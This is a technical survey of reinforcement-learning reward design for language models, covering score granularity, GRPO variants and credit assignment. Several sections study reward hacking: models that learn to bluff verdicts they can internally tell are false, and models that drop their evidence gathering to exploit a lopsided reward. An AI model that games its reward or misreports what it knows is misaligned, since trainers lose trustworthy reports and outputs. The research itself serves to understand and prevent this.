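A run below the threshold can still recover if the model's attempts improve quickly enough. To test whether recovery depends on this improvement, Bottman and Oblomkov compared two rewards on the logic puzzles. The checker gave $r$ only if the model's list was valid. The lottery gave $r$ at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. On the easier task, the lottery rewarded 77.2% of valid attempts and 77.3% of invalid ones.

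At the start, an attempt therefore receives the same average reward under either scheme. With the lottery, the quality of an attempt no longer affects its expected reward, so the reward for "underivable" also becomes category-level. Any difference between the runs should come from the information in the check.

The table shows honesty at the end of training, which lasted 160 steps for the runs at 0.95 and 0.92 and 100 steps for the others.

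| Task | $pr/b$ | Honesty with the checker | Honesty with the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0.80 | 0% (two seeds) | 0% (one run) |
| Easier | 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% (one run) |
| Easier | 0.95 | 68–85% (four runs) | 0–1% (four runs) |
| Easier | 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% (one run) |
| Harder | 0.92 | 20–47% (three runs) | 0–0.2% (three runs) |

At 0.95, $b$ was 0.6 and $r$ was 0.737, so attempts at first earned about 0.57 on average, slightly less than a bluff. In a group with two bluffs and six attempts, the mean reward would be about 0.58. A bluff would have an advantage of about +0.02, a valid attempt +0.16 and an invalid one −0.58. So the checker makes attempts rarer overall but increases the share that are valid. Under the lottery, valid and invalid attempts have the same average advantage, so training does not favor the valid ones.

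In all four checked runs at 0.95, honesty at first fell to between 6% and 48%, while the success rate rose from 77% to 86–87%. This raised the average reward for an attempt to about 0.64, above the 0.6 for a bluff. Honesty then recovered. In the training samples, a shift toward attempting easier puzzles accounted for about 1 point of a 12-point gain in success rate. The other 11 came from better attempts on puzzles of the same difficulty.

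Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because attempts must become profitable before bluffs crowd them out. At 0.80, bluffs crowded out attempts even with the checker. On the harder task at 0.92, the checked runs fell to 4–15% honest by step 40 and then climbed slowly, but none reached 60%. Before these runs finished, the researchers had recorded predictions from a simulation, which gave each checked run a 4–13% chance of reaching 60% and predicted that every lottery run would collapse.

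Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five checked runs survived and no lottery run did. But in the simulation of the easier task, either outcome was possible only between about 0.92 and 0.95. Above the threshold, even the lottery kept the model honest, although it didn't improve the model's attempts.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training with graders that make mistakes. In that analysis, training improves a policy if the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and makes it worse if the grader accepts wrong answers more often. If the two rates are equal, as in the lottery, training has no consistent direction.

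A larger model can also learn to give a verdict without looking for evidence. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge competition programs and gave it tools for running its own tests. In one run, they rewarded it only for giving the right verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, always answering "unaccepted" would have been right 85% of the time. The training reward rose, but accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and the model's tool use fell from 4.9 times per program to less than once.

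This reward was per-instance because it depended on whether each program was correct. But the mix of programs was lopsided, so a model could still earn a high reward by calling every program "unaccepted". Deng and colleagues' main reward therefore gives only 0.05 for a correct "unaccepted" verdict and another 0.75 for an input that breaks the program. It also gives small rewards for intermediate steps. A model trained with it broke 62.7% of faulty programs, up from 40.6%. On a test with two faulty programs for every correct one, its verdict accuracy rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. Answering "unaccepted" every time would have scored about 67%. The main training also penalised long answers, so the new rewards may not account for all of the improvement.

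### Paying too much for "buggy"

A higher $r$ may hurt, although the simple threshold implies that it can only help. If updates on correct programs affect verdicts on buggy ones, then updates on buggy programs also affect verdicts on correct ones, and a strong enough push toward "buggy" will spread to correct programs. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from the couplings that this effect would outweigh the correct programs' own pull when $pr/b$ exceeded about 2.2.

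They tested the code models on 337 buggy and 337 correct programs. The last column below shows the share of all verdicts that were right, which is the average of the two columns before it. The trained models are from step 100, except for Phi at 1.25, which is from step 200.

| Model | $pr/b$ | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | All verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
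| Qwen2.5-Coder | Before training | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi | Before training | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| Phi | 0.95 | 3% | 100% | 51.5% |
| Phi | 1.25 | 49% | 94% | 71.5% |
| Phi | 2 | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| Phi | 3 | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

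At a ratio of 3, the models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time, although calling a correct program buggy never earns a reward. Qwen2.5-Coder's verdicts were less accurate overall than before training, and Phi's were no more accurate. Ranked by honesty alone, these runs would be the best in the table. The results are consistent with a ceiling near 2.2 but don't locate it precisely, because each row is a single run and the researchers tried no ratio between 2 and 3.

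The ceiling is also just above the 2.1 needed for honesty to rise from the start. So on code, almost any ratio high enough to avoid the early dip also teaches the model to report bugs that aren't there. On the easier logic task, the predicted ceiling was near 4, partly because "derivable" with a valid proof earned 1, more than the unchecked reward of 0.6. Even the highest ratio tested, 3, had little effect on derivable puzzles.

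Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, found a similar effect in models trained to repair programs. Their training set contained only buggy programs, and the usual reward depended only on whether the repaired program passed its tests. After training with this reward, a 4-billion-parameter model asked to fix programs that were already correct left 19.3% of them unchanged, down from 30.6% before training. A reward that also scored whether each edit was necessary raised this to 48.0%, and the model repaired buggy programs about as well.

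### Paying generously, then cutting

A trainer who wants to use a ratio below the starting model's threshold can raise the model's success rate first. Bottman and Oblomkov propose training with the checker at a high ratio, then cutting $r$ once the success rate has risen enough to keep $pr/b$ above 1 after the cut. By then the pull from the other kind of example has also weakened, so the model should avoid the early dip. Gao and colleagues' two-stage schedule for abstention similarly gave the model time to improve before the full reward applied.

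On the easier task, they trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised its success rate from 77% to 87%. They then cut the reward to a level that had given the original model a ratio of 0.95 but now gave 1.06. Bluffs returned, reaching about 8% of the training answers on underivable puzzles, but declined again because attempts earned more. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for another 100 steps, whereas in models trained with the lower reward from the start it had fallen to 6–48% before recovering.

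Using the lottery in the generous phase kept the model honest but left its success rate at 76%. After the same cut, with the checker now in place, its honesty rate fell to 29% before ending at 83%. So generous rewards alone didn't prevent the dip, though the comparison has only one run per condition.

For the harder task, the generous phase gave a reward of 1 for either verdict with a valid proof or list, and 0 otherwise. This raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. The researchers then switched to the rewards that had been 0.92 for the original model. Three runs from the improved model stayed at least 67% honest throughout and ended at 78–82%, compared with 20–47% for models trained on those rewards from the start.

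During the generous phase, when an unproved "derivable" earned no reward, the models stayed at least 90% honest. If a checker can confirm both verdicts, a trainer can keep the rewards from that phase. The schedule is meant for tasks such as judging code, where one verdict has no proof to check, but Bottman and Oblomkov tested it only on the logic puzzles.

### What a collapsed model can still tell apart

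A model that calls every puzzle derivable might have lost the ability to recognise the underivable ones. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, when it separated the two kinds of puzzle with 99% accuracy on the easier task, then applied it unchanged to the trained models.

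In the ten collapsed models from that task, a randomly chosen derivable puzzle still scored higher on the probe than a randomly chosen underivable one 92–99% of the time. But the scores of underivable puzzles had moved toward "derivable", so the probe misclassified 55–98% of them at its original cut-off. On the harder task, where the probe was initially 90% accurate, the scores of the two kinds of puzzle also remained mostly separate after a collapse.

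Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth but no longer report it, so they call the behaviour bluffing. The probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it when choosing a verdict. Retraining might therefore restore honest answers without teaching the distinction again, but the researchers didn't try this on the fully collapsed models.

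## Merging outcomes into fewer score levels

A trainer who gives the same reward for every "correct" verdict has merged two outcomes, a true verdict and a false one. Most rewards merge outcomes. A pass mark, for example, gives a barely adequate answer the same score as an excellent one. Merging is sometimes harmless or even helpful, but it can also let a model raise its score by getting worse.

### A robot that cleans three rooms

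Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which measures what the trainer wants, with a proxy, the reward used in training. They call the pair hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If $J(\pi)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns, this means that there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

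$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

A simplification is a special kind of unhackable proxy. It gives the same value to some policies that the true reward separates, but it never reverses their order:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \;\Rightarrow\; J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \le J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

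It also has to keep every tie in the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 1 point and cleaning the bedroom is worth 1.5, but the proxy reward gives one point for any clean room.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy | True value if the kitchen is worth 2 | True value if the kitchen is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
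| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If the kitchen is worth 2, any two rooms are worth more than any single room, so counting rooms is a simplification. If the kitchen is worth 3, it's worth more than the attic and bedroom together, but counting rooms gives it half as many points. A robot that switched from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the other two rooms would then raise its score while doing a worse job.

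If all three rooms are equally valuable, the trainer can also safely leave the kitchen out and reward only the attic and bedroom. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, even though cleaning both is worth more. "Safe" here means only that the reward isn't hackable, and a robot with no reward for the kitchen may still never clean it.

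### Policies that act at random

A proxy that is safe when the robot does the same thing every day can be hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose the kitchen is worth 2, so that counting rooms is safe in the first case. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 1 point a day, and its work is worth 2. A robot that cleans the attic every day and the bedroom on a random one day in ten averages 1.1 points a day, but its work is worth only 1.15 on average. Counting rooms therefore ranks the second robot higher, even though its work is worth less.

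Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The problem remains even when considering only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

For any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without tying them all. A simplification exists only under further conditions. In one example with four deterministic policies, giving any three the same value forced the fourth to tie with them.

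A language model is a randomised policy, so the stricter result applies. Suppose a wrong answer is worth 0, a partly right one 0.4 and a fully right one 1, and the trainer passes any answer that is at least partly right. A model that is always partly right passes every time but averages only 0.4, while a model that is fully right half the time and wrong otherwise passes half the time and averages 0.5. The pass rate therefore ranks the worse model higher. Passing only fully right answers can also reverse a ranking. A model that is fully right 30% of the time and partly right otherwise averages 0.58, but it passes less often than the model that is wrong half the time.

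The theorem applies equally to a fine proxy with small errors, so it doesn't favour fine scores in particular. A hackable reward also doesn't mean that training will find the harmful change, because the definition counts policies that training is very unlikely to reach. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also notes its strictness. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, a trainer has to prevent reward hacking by restricting the possible policies or limiting how hard training optimises the proxy. A KL penalty is one way to do that.

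### Fine scores for equally good answers

Merging can also remove errors. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a question with several correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8, a higher score than Farah's.

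Even a reward model that never ranks a worse answer above a better one can mislead training. Viswanathan and colleagues write the reward as

$$r = s\,u + d + \eta$$

where $u$ is the answer's true quality in whole numbers, $s$ and $d$ are constants, and $\eta$ is an error smaller than half of $s$. With $s = 1$ and $d = 0$, wrong answers score between −0.5 and 0.5 and right ones between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose a flashy style adds 0.4 and a plain one adds 0.1. A model that is always right in plain style averages 1.1. A model that is right 80% of the time in flashy style averages 1.2, so training would favour it.

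A cut-off at 0.5 would remove the error. Every correct answer would score 1 and every wrong one 0, so the two-level reward would rank all policies correctly, including randomised ones. This doesn't contradict Skalse and colleagues' theorem, because here the coarse reward is the true one and the fine reward is the flawed proxy.

In practice, trainers don't know where the cut-offs should be. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated them by scoring each answer repeatedly with random parts of the reward model switched off, then using the variation in scores to group the answers. In one experiment, they mixed a reward for following instructions with an irrelevant reward for style. Training on the original scores improved style but harmed instruction-following, and training on the grouped scores largely avoided this trade-off. In a more realistic test on instructions and mathematics, grouping was never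 significantly worse than using the original scores and was often much better.

Fine scores are also easier for another reward to override, because it can outweigh a small lead in quality but usually not the difference between a pass and a fail. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) applied the same length adjustment to fine and two-level quality scores for stored groups of answers. The adjustment reversed the sign of an answer's advantage in 11.73% of cases with fine scores and 0.30% with two levels.

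### Experiments with more and fewer levels

With too few score levels, a model may have nothing to learn from. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a pass/fail reward gave credit to only 21 of 6,000 answers. Even answers that met about 90% of the weighted criteria got zero. With six answers per group, at least 979 of the 1,000 groups would have had only zero scores, leaving no differences to learn from. Two graded rewards gave some credit to 62.2% of answers.

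When a model already succeeds fairly often, extra levels may add little. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained a model to take a screenshot and an instruction, such as "open the colour picker", and output the point to click. Their two-level reward was 1 for a point inside the target's box and −1 for one outside. Their six-level reward also depended on distance. Misses scored from −1 when distant to −0.1 when near, and hits scored from 0.1 just inside the edge to 1 near the centre.

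About half of the model's errors before this training were near misses, so the researchers had reason to expect the extra levels to help, but they hardly helped.

| Score levels | Average accuracy on three tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 65.1% |
| 4 | 65.2% |
| 6 | 65.2% |
| 8 | 64.8% |

The tests count any point inside the box as correct, so moving closer to the centre doesn't raise a model's score. The small model also had little room to improve through reinforcement learning because it had already learned from 700,000 examples. In the main experiments, reinforcement learning raised its average from 66.4% to only 68.4%. Feizi and colleagues did find that a fully continuous reward gave a weak training signal and that the two-level reward was more stable.

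*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) also found little difference when it replaced exact match with F1, a partial-credit measure, to train a model to use tools. Average accuracy on five tests was 48.2% with F1 and 48.0% with exact match. Jayadas and colleagues had found a clearer benefit from F1. One possible reason for the difference is that *Knowing When to Ask* used PPO, which doesn't need answers in the same group to have different scores.

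In *R3S* (2026), a model translated mathematics problems and earned a reward if it could then solve the translations. A two-level reward required only one successful attempt. A three-level reward gave half credit when the model solved the translation noticeably less often than the English original. Average accuracy in languages other than English was 47.4% with two levels and 46.8% with three. The success rate is noisy with only a few attempts per translation, so the third level may mostly have added noise.

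### A four-point scale against a ten-point one

Extra levels create another problem in GRPO, because they let a failed answer score above its group's average if the other answers are worse. This can't happen with two levels. Garg and Venkatesh (2025), in *The Peril of Preference*, give an example in which a model must rate the correct one of two programs higher. It gets them the wrong way round and earns −1, but the group's average is −1.125, so its advantage is +0.125 and training reinforces the mistake. In an early batch of training, 18% of all attempts were failures with a positive advantage.

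Their alternative, CoRPO, doesn't let the baseline fall below the lowest acceptable reward, which here is zero:

$$A_i = r_i - \max\big(0,\; \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)\big)$$

The mistaken answer then has an advantage of −1. CoRPO's overall benefit was small. After training on programs, the CoRPO model judged 90.1% of pairs of mathematics answers correctly in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 88.8% for GRPO. GRPO did slightly better on programs, with 87.8% against 87.2%.

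Garg and Venkatesh also compared two rating scales for the model to use, both with CoRPO. One ran from 0 to 10 and the other had only four values: −2, −1, 1 and 2.

| Test | Measure | 0 to 10 | Four points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Average accuracy over 16 attempts | 37% | 56% |
| Programs | Right at least once in 16 attempts | 85% | 83% |
| Outside the training domain | Average accuracy over 16 attempts | 50% | 53% |
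| Outside the training domain | Right at least once in 16 attempts | 82% | 82% |

The four-point model was much more consistent on programs, although there were slightly fewer pairs that it solved at least once. The longer-scale model's 37% is below the 50% expected from random choice, so that model may often have given both programs the same rating or failed to give a usable one.

Other things changed along with the number of levels. The four-point scale has negative values and no neutral one, and the prompt explains each value in words, such as "likely incorrect" for −1. A correct ranking earned a reward of 0.5 or 1, depending on the difference between the ratings, and a tie or wrong ranking earned a penalty of −1 or −2, so the gap between the smaller penalty and the smaller reward was three times the gap between the two rewards. An earlier version of the paper used ratings from 0 to 10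 and a reward that varied smoothly with the difference between them.

The sign of the reward matters more in CoRPO than in GRPO. Adding 5 to every reward in a GRPO group changes nothing, because the average also rises by 5. In CoRPO, it could turn a penalised failure into a reinforced one. Garg and Venkatesh attribute the improvement to a stronger signal from coarser scores, but comparing these two scales can't separate that effect from those of the changes in sign, spacing and wording. A test of the number of levels alone would keep the same line between success and failure and merge scores only with others on the same side of it.

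### Credit for correct but vague labels

In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name what is in a picture without a list of options. For a picture of a golden-winged warbler, "warbler" and "bird" are also correct but less informative. They used 3,000 pictures of birds for training and tested the model on flowers, food and pets.

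Their simplest reward gave 1 for a label at least as specific as the reference label and 0 for anything else. Three other versions added partial credit for vaguer answers. The combined score in the table is the harmonic mean of correctness and specificity.

| Reward | Exact or more specific | Wrong | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% | 15.4% | 0.790 |
| Exact label only | 56.8% | 21.5% | 0.825 |
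| Also 0.75 for a close parent category ("warbler") | 67.5% | 16.4% | 0.875 |
| Also 0.5 for a generic label ("bird") | 64.7% | 12.6% | 0.878 |
| Also 0.25 for abstaining | 65.3% | 16.5% | 0.871 |
| SpeciaRL | 69.0% | 15.2% | 0.883 |

The all-or-nothing reward made the model's answers more specific but also more often wrong. Because "bird" scores no higher than a wrong species under this reward, guessing a species can only help the score. The same is true of guessing when "I don't know" scores the same as an error. More surprisingly, partial credit also produced more exact labels than the all-or-nothing reward did. It may have let the model learn from groups where no attempt was exact.

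SpeciaRL, the best of the rewards, has only two levels. For each picture, it finds the most informative correct label among the model's ten attempts, then gives 1 to every label at least that informative and 0 to the rest. If the best attempt is "warbler", "warbler" earns 1 and "bird" earns 0. If another attempt gives the exact species, "warbler" also earns 0. The model therefore doesn't lose reward for failing to name a species that none of its attempts identified.

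Its lead over the best graded reward is only 0.005 and depends on the number of attempts. The combined score was the same with five attempts as with ten, but with 15 it fell to 0.824, about the same as with the all-or-nothing reward. Angheben and colleagues suggest that the drop may reflect a weakness of larger groups in GRPO.

### Distinctions lost after scoring

Even if the graders separate two outcomes, the training method can merge them again. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe how this happens when a trainer adds up several rewards before applying GRPO. Suppose an answer gets one point for being correct and another for being short, and a group has two answers. Their totals might be 0 and 1, or 0 and 2. As with graded penalties, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap, so the advantages are −1 and +1 either way, and meeting both goals counts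 no more than meeting one. (Liu and colleagues get ±0.71 because they calculate the standard deviation slightly differently.)

Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \frac{r_{1,i} - \text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{std}(r_1)} + \frac{r_{2,i} - \text{mean}(r_2)}{\text{std}(r_2)}$$

It then rescales the results across the whole batch. Before that rescaling, totals of 0 and 1 give −1 and +1, while totals of 0 and 2 give −2 and +2.

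GDPO can also separate answers with the same total, as in this invented group of four.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GDPO favours answer A because only one answer in the group is correct, not because the trainer values correctness more. If two answers were correct and the only short answer was wrong, GDPO would favour the short one.

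GDPO doesn't recover every lost distinction. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being correct and 1 for being short. If two of three answers are correct but long, and the third is wrong but short, all three total 1, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case, but with equal weights, each answer's two normalised rewards are opposites and add up to zero.

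In the paper's experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. On a test of using software tools, a small model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the required format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also preserves the difference between totals of 1 and 2, but it gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers. In programming with three rewards, GDPO and GRPO produced programs that passed about as many tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the length limit less often.

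Changing which outcomes shared a score helped more in one case. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. At first, a short wrong answer earned as much as a long correct one, and the model quickly learned to be short at the expense of accuracy. Cutting the weight on length to a half had little effect on how often it exceeded the limit. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers:

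| Outcome | Original total | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

The new reward scores long correct answers differently from short wrong ones, and gives all wrong answers the same score regardless of length. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training. It also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%, compared with 85.6% before training. With GRPO, the change raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%.

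### The scale on which people give feedback

People who rate AI outputs for training usually have more than two options. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) lists projects that used scales of 3 to 19 points. It also cites earlier studies in which finer feedback helped, including one where a three-point scale required fewer questions than a two-point scale to reach the same performance.

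In their own study, they examined how much a small group's ratings reveal about a larger population. They asked 39 people in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then merged the answers into 5-point and 2-point versions. They used some people's answers to predict the distribution of the others' answers. One method adjusted the proportion of people who gave each answer toward a prior estimate. The other used a model trained to make the prediction.

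On a 2-point scale, the trained model needed almost as many people as averaging to reach the same accuracy. It needed about 44% fewer on a 5-point scale and about 54% fewer on an 11-point scale. To estimate how many people would answer 2 or less, averaging uses only whether each person in the sample did. It treats an answer of 3 the same as an answer of 5, whereas the trained model can use the fact that 3 is closer to the cut-off.

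A finer scale is therefore of limited use if the trainer later discards the detail. For example, turning OpenAI's seven-point safety ratings into comparisons removed the difference between a narrow preference and a wide one. Kagrecha and colleagues tested opinions about society, not ratings of AI answers. They also created the shorter scales by merging levels, so they didn't test whether people answer more consistently when given fewer options.

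## Scoring parts of an answer instead of the whole

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which parts are good or bad. Training on that score makes good and bad sentences alike more probable if it is high, or less probable if it is low. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an output earned its reward.

### Penalising the correct steps of a failed solution

GRPO with whole-answer rewards gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it doesn't attempt credit assignment within the answer. *CAPO* (2025) compares two wrong solutions to a mathematics problem, one that uses the right logic but is off by one at the end, and one that uses an irrelevant method from the start. A right-or-wrong reward penalises them equally. *TACO* (2026) describes the same problem in models that use tools. Training reinforces a useless tool call if the final answer happens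 to be right, and penalises sound reasoning if a later tool call spoils the answer.

Whole-answer rewards work because these errors partly cancel out over many samples. A step that makes success more likely appears more often in successful attempts, so on average training makes it more probable. But with only eight attempts at a problem, a good opening step may appear only in the failures, and training then makes it less probable.

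Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how penalties for wrong answers affect the probability of right ones. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem from three small models and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. For each problem, they started from the original model, made one GRPO update and checked how the probability of the right answers had changed. The update should have raised this probability, but for many problems it barely rose, and for one of the models it often fell. When the researchers removed the penalties for wrong answers, it usually rose much more.

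The problem arises because right and wrong answers overlap. In one example, a model was asked how many odd primes there are below 30. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight instead of nine. Most of its steps used nearly the same words as a right answer. The same weights produce both answers, so penalising those words in one makes them less probable in the other. The most harmful penalties fell on words in correct steps, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection". *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives the same effect for models that use tools, and shows that it grows as failed answers become more similar to correct ones.

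In a full training run, average accuracy on five tests was 41.1% with ordinary GRPO and 39.8% with every penalty removed. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty only on the tokens that did most to lower the probability of right answers. This raised average accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points in five comparisons. The gains are uncertain because some of the tests are very small. The largest gain came almost entirely from five more correct answers on a test that seems to have had 40 questions.

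### Scoring each sentence for toxicity

Wu and colleagues had tested a more direct remedy in 2023, which was to give each part of an answer its own reward. In their first experiment, GPT-2 continued pieces of web text that tend to provoke toxic language. Perspective, a program that detects toxicity, rated the result from 0 to 1. The whole-answer reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. The sentence-level reward was the change in toxicity that each sentence caused:

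$$r_j = \text{Tox}(y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}) - \text{Tox}(y_1, \ldots, y_j)$$

Here $y_j$ is sentence $j$. Suppose the toxicity starts at 0 and is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and 0.5 after the third. The sentences then receive rewards of −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, so the second sentence is penalized most. The whole-answer reward would be a single 0.5 at the end.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
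|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Whole-answer reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity here is the highest rating among four continuations of a prompt, averaged over the prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a larger model, so a lower figure suggests more fluent writing. The sentence-level reward reduced toxicity further and faster, with almost no loss of fluency.

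This is a clean test of credit assignment because both rewards rank finished texts identically and differ only in where in the text the reward is given. The sentence rewards in the example add up to −0.5, which is the whole-answer reward minus 1, and that difference is the same for every continuation of a prompt. However, the experiment was narrow because the texts were at most 48 tokens long and Perspective supplied both the reward and the final measurement.

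### Separate rewards for three kinds of error

In their second experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a model to answer questions from supplied passages, and also used separate rewards for different types of error. Annotators marked the errors in about 2,800 answers, and the researchers trained three reward models on these marks. The first scored each sub-sentence (the text between commas or semicolons) for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. The second scored each sentence for false or unverifiable claims. The third scored the whole answer for missing information, because an omission has no particular location.

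The reward for the token at position $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

$R_k(x,y,j)$ is reward model $k$'s score for part $j$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $w_k$ is that model's weight, and $L_k$ is the number of parts it scores. $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ is 1 at the last token of part $j$ and 0 elsewhere, so each score is applied at the end of its part. The final term is the KL penalty with strength $\beta$, where $a_t$ is the token, $s_t$ is the text before it, $P_\theta$ is the policy and $P_{\text{init}}$ is the starting model.

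For comparison, the researchers trained another model with a single reward based on which of two whole answers people preferred.

| Training | Sub-sentences with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| Whole-answer preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Three separate rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

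These figures come from the three reward models used in training, so they favour the method that used those models as rewards, but human annotators found the same pattern. They judged the fine-grained method's answers more complete in 19.5% of 200 comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Overall, they preferred its answers in 30.5% of comparisons and the other model's in 24.5%, a difference of only 12 comparisons.

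Better credit assignment may not explain all of the improvement. The reward model for overall preference picked the answer that people preferred 57.2% of the time, not far above chance. The completeness model, which also scored whole answers, was right in 70.9% of its comparisons. So the fine-grained method also graded more accurately, because it scored specific faults rather than overall preference.

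Changing the weights changed the kind of answer the model gave. Wu and colleagues varied the relevance weight and kept the weights for facts at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3.

| Relevance weight | Length compared with a weight of 0.3 | No relevance error | No factual error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24% shorter | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | – | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 11% longer | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

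Such small changes in the relevance weight may have mattered because they can determine whether accurate but irrelevant text earns a net reward. Each part scores +1 or −1 before weighting. An accurate sentence with two irrelevant sub-sentences earns 0.5 for accuracy and loses twice the relevance weight. Its net reward is −0.3 at a relevance weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 0.2.

Removing a reward altogether had larger effects. Without the relevance reward, answers became about 75% longer because the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factual reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made many things up. Without the completeness reward, its answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information.

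### Learning part scores from whole-answer labels

Most preference datasets record only which of two complete answers someone chose. Several later methods use these labels to learn scores for parts of an answer. They combine the part scores into a score for the whole answer, then adjust the part scores until the preferred answer scores higher. A phrase that often appears in preferred answers can earn a high score even though nobody labelled the phrase itself.

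Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, divide text into segments, which are usually short phrases. A new segment starts wherever a language model is unusually uncertain about the next token, since the continuation of a phrase is easier to predict than its beginning. The score for the whole answer is the average of its segment scores:

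$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(e(x,y^w) - e(x,y^l)\big)$$

$T$ is the number of segments, $a_t$ is a segment and $s_t$ is everything before it. The preferred answer is $y^w$, the rejected one is $y^l$, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between their scores into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. During reinforcement learning, each segment's score is spread evenly over its tokens.

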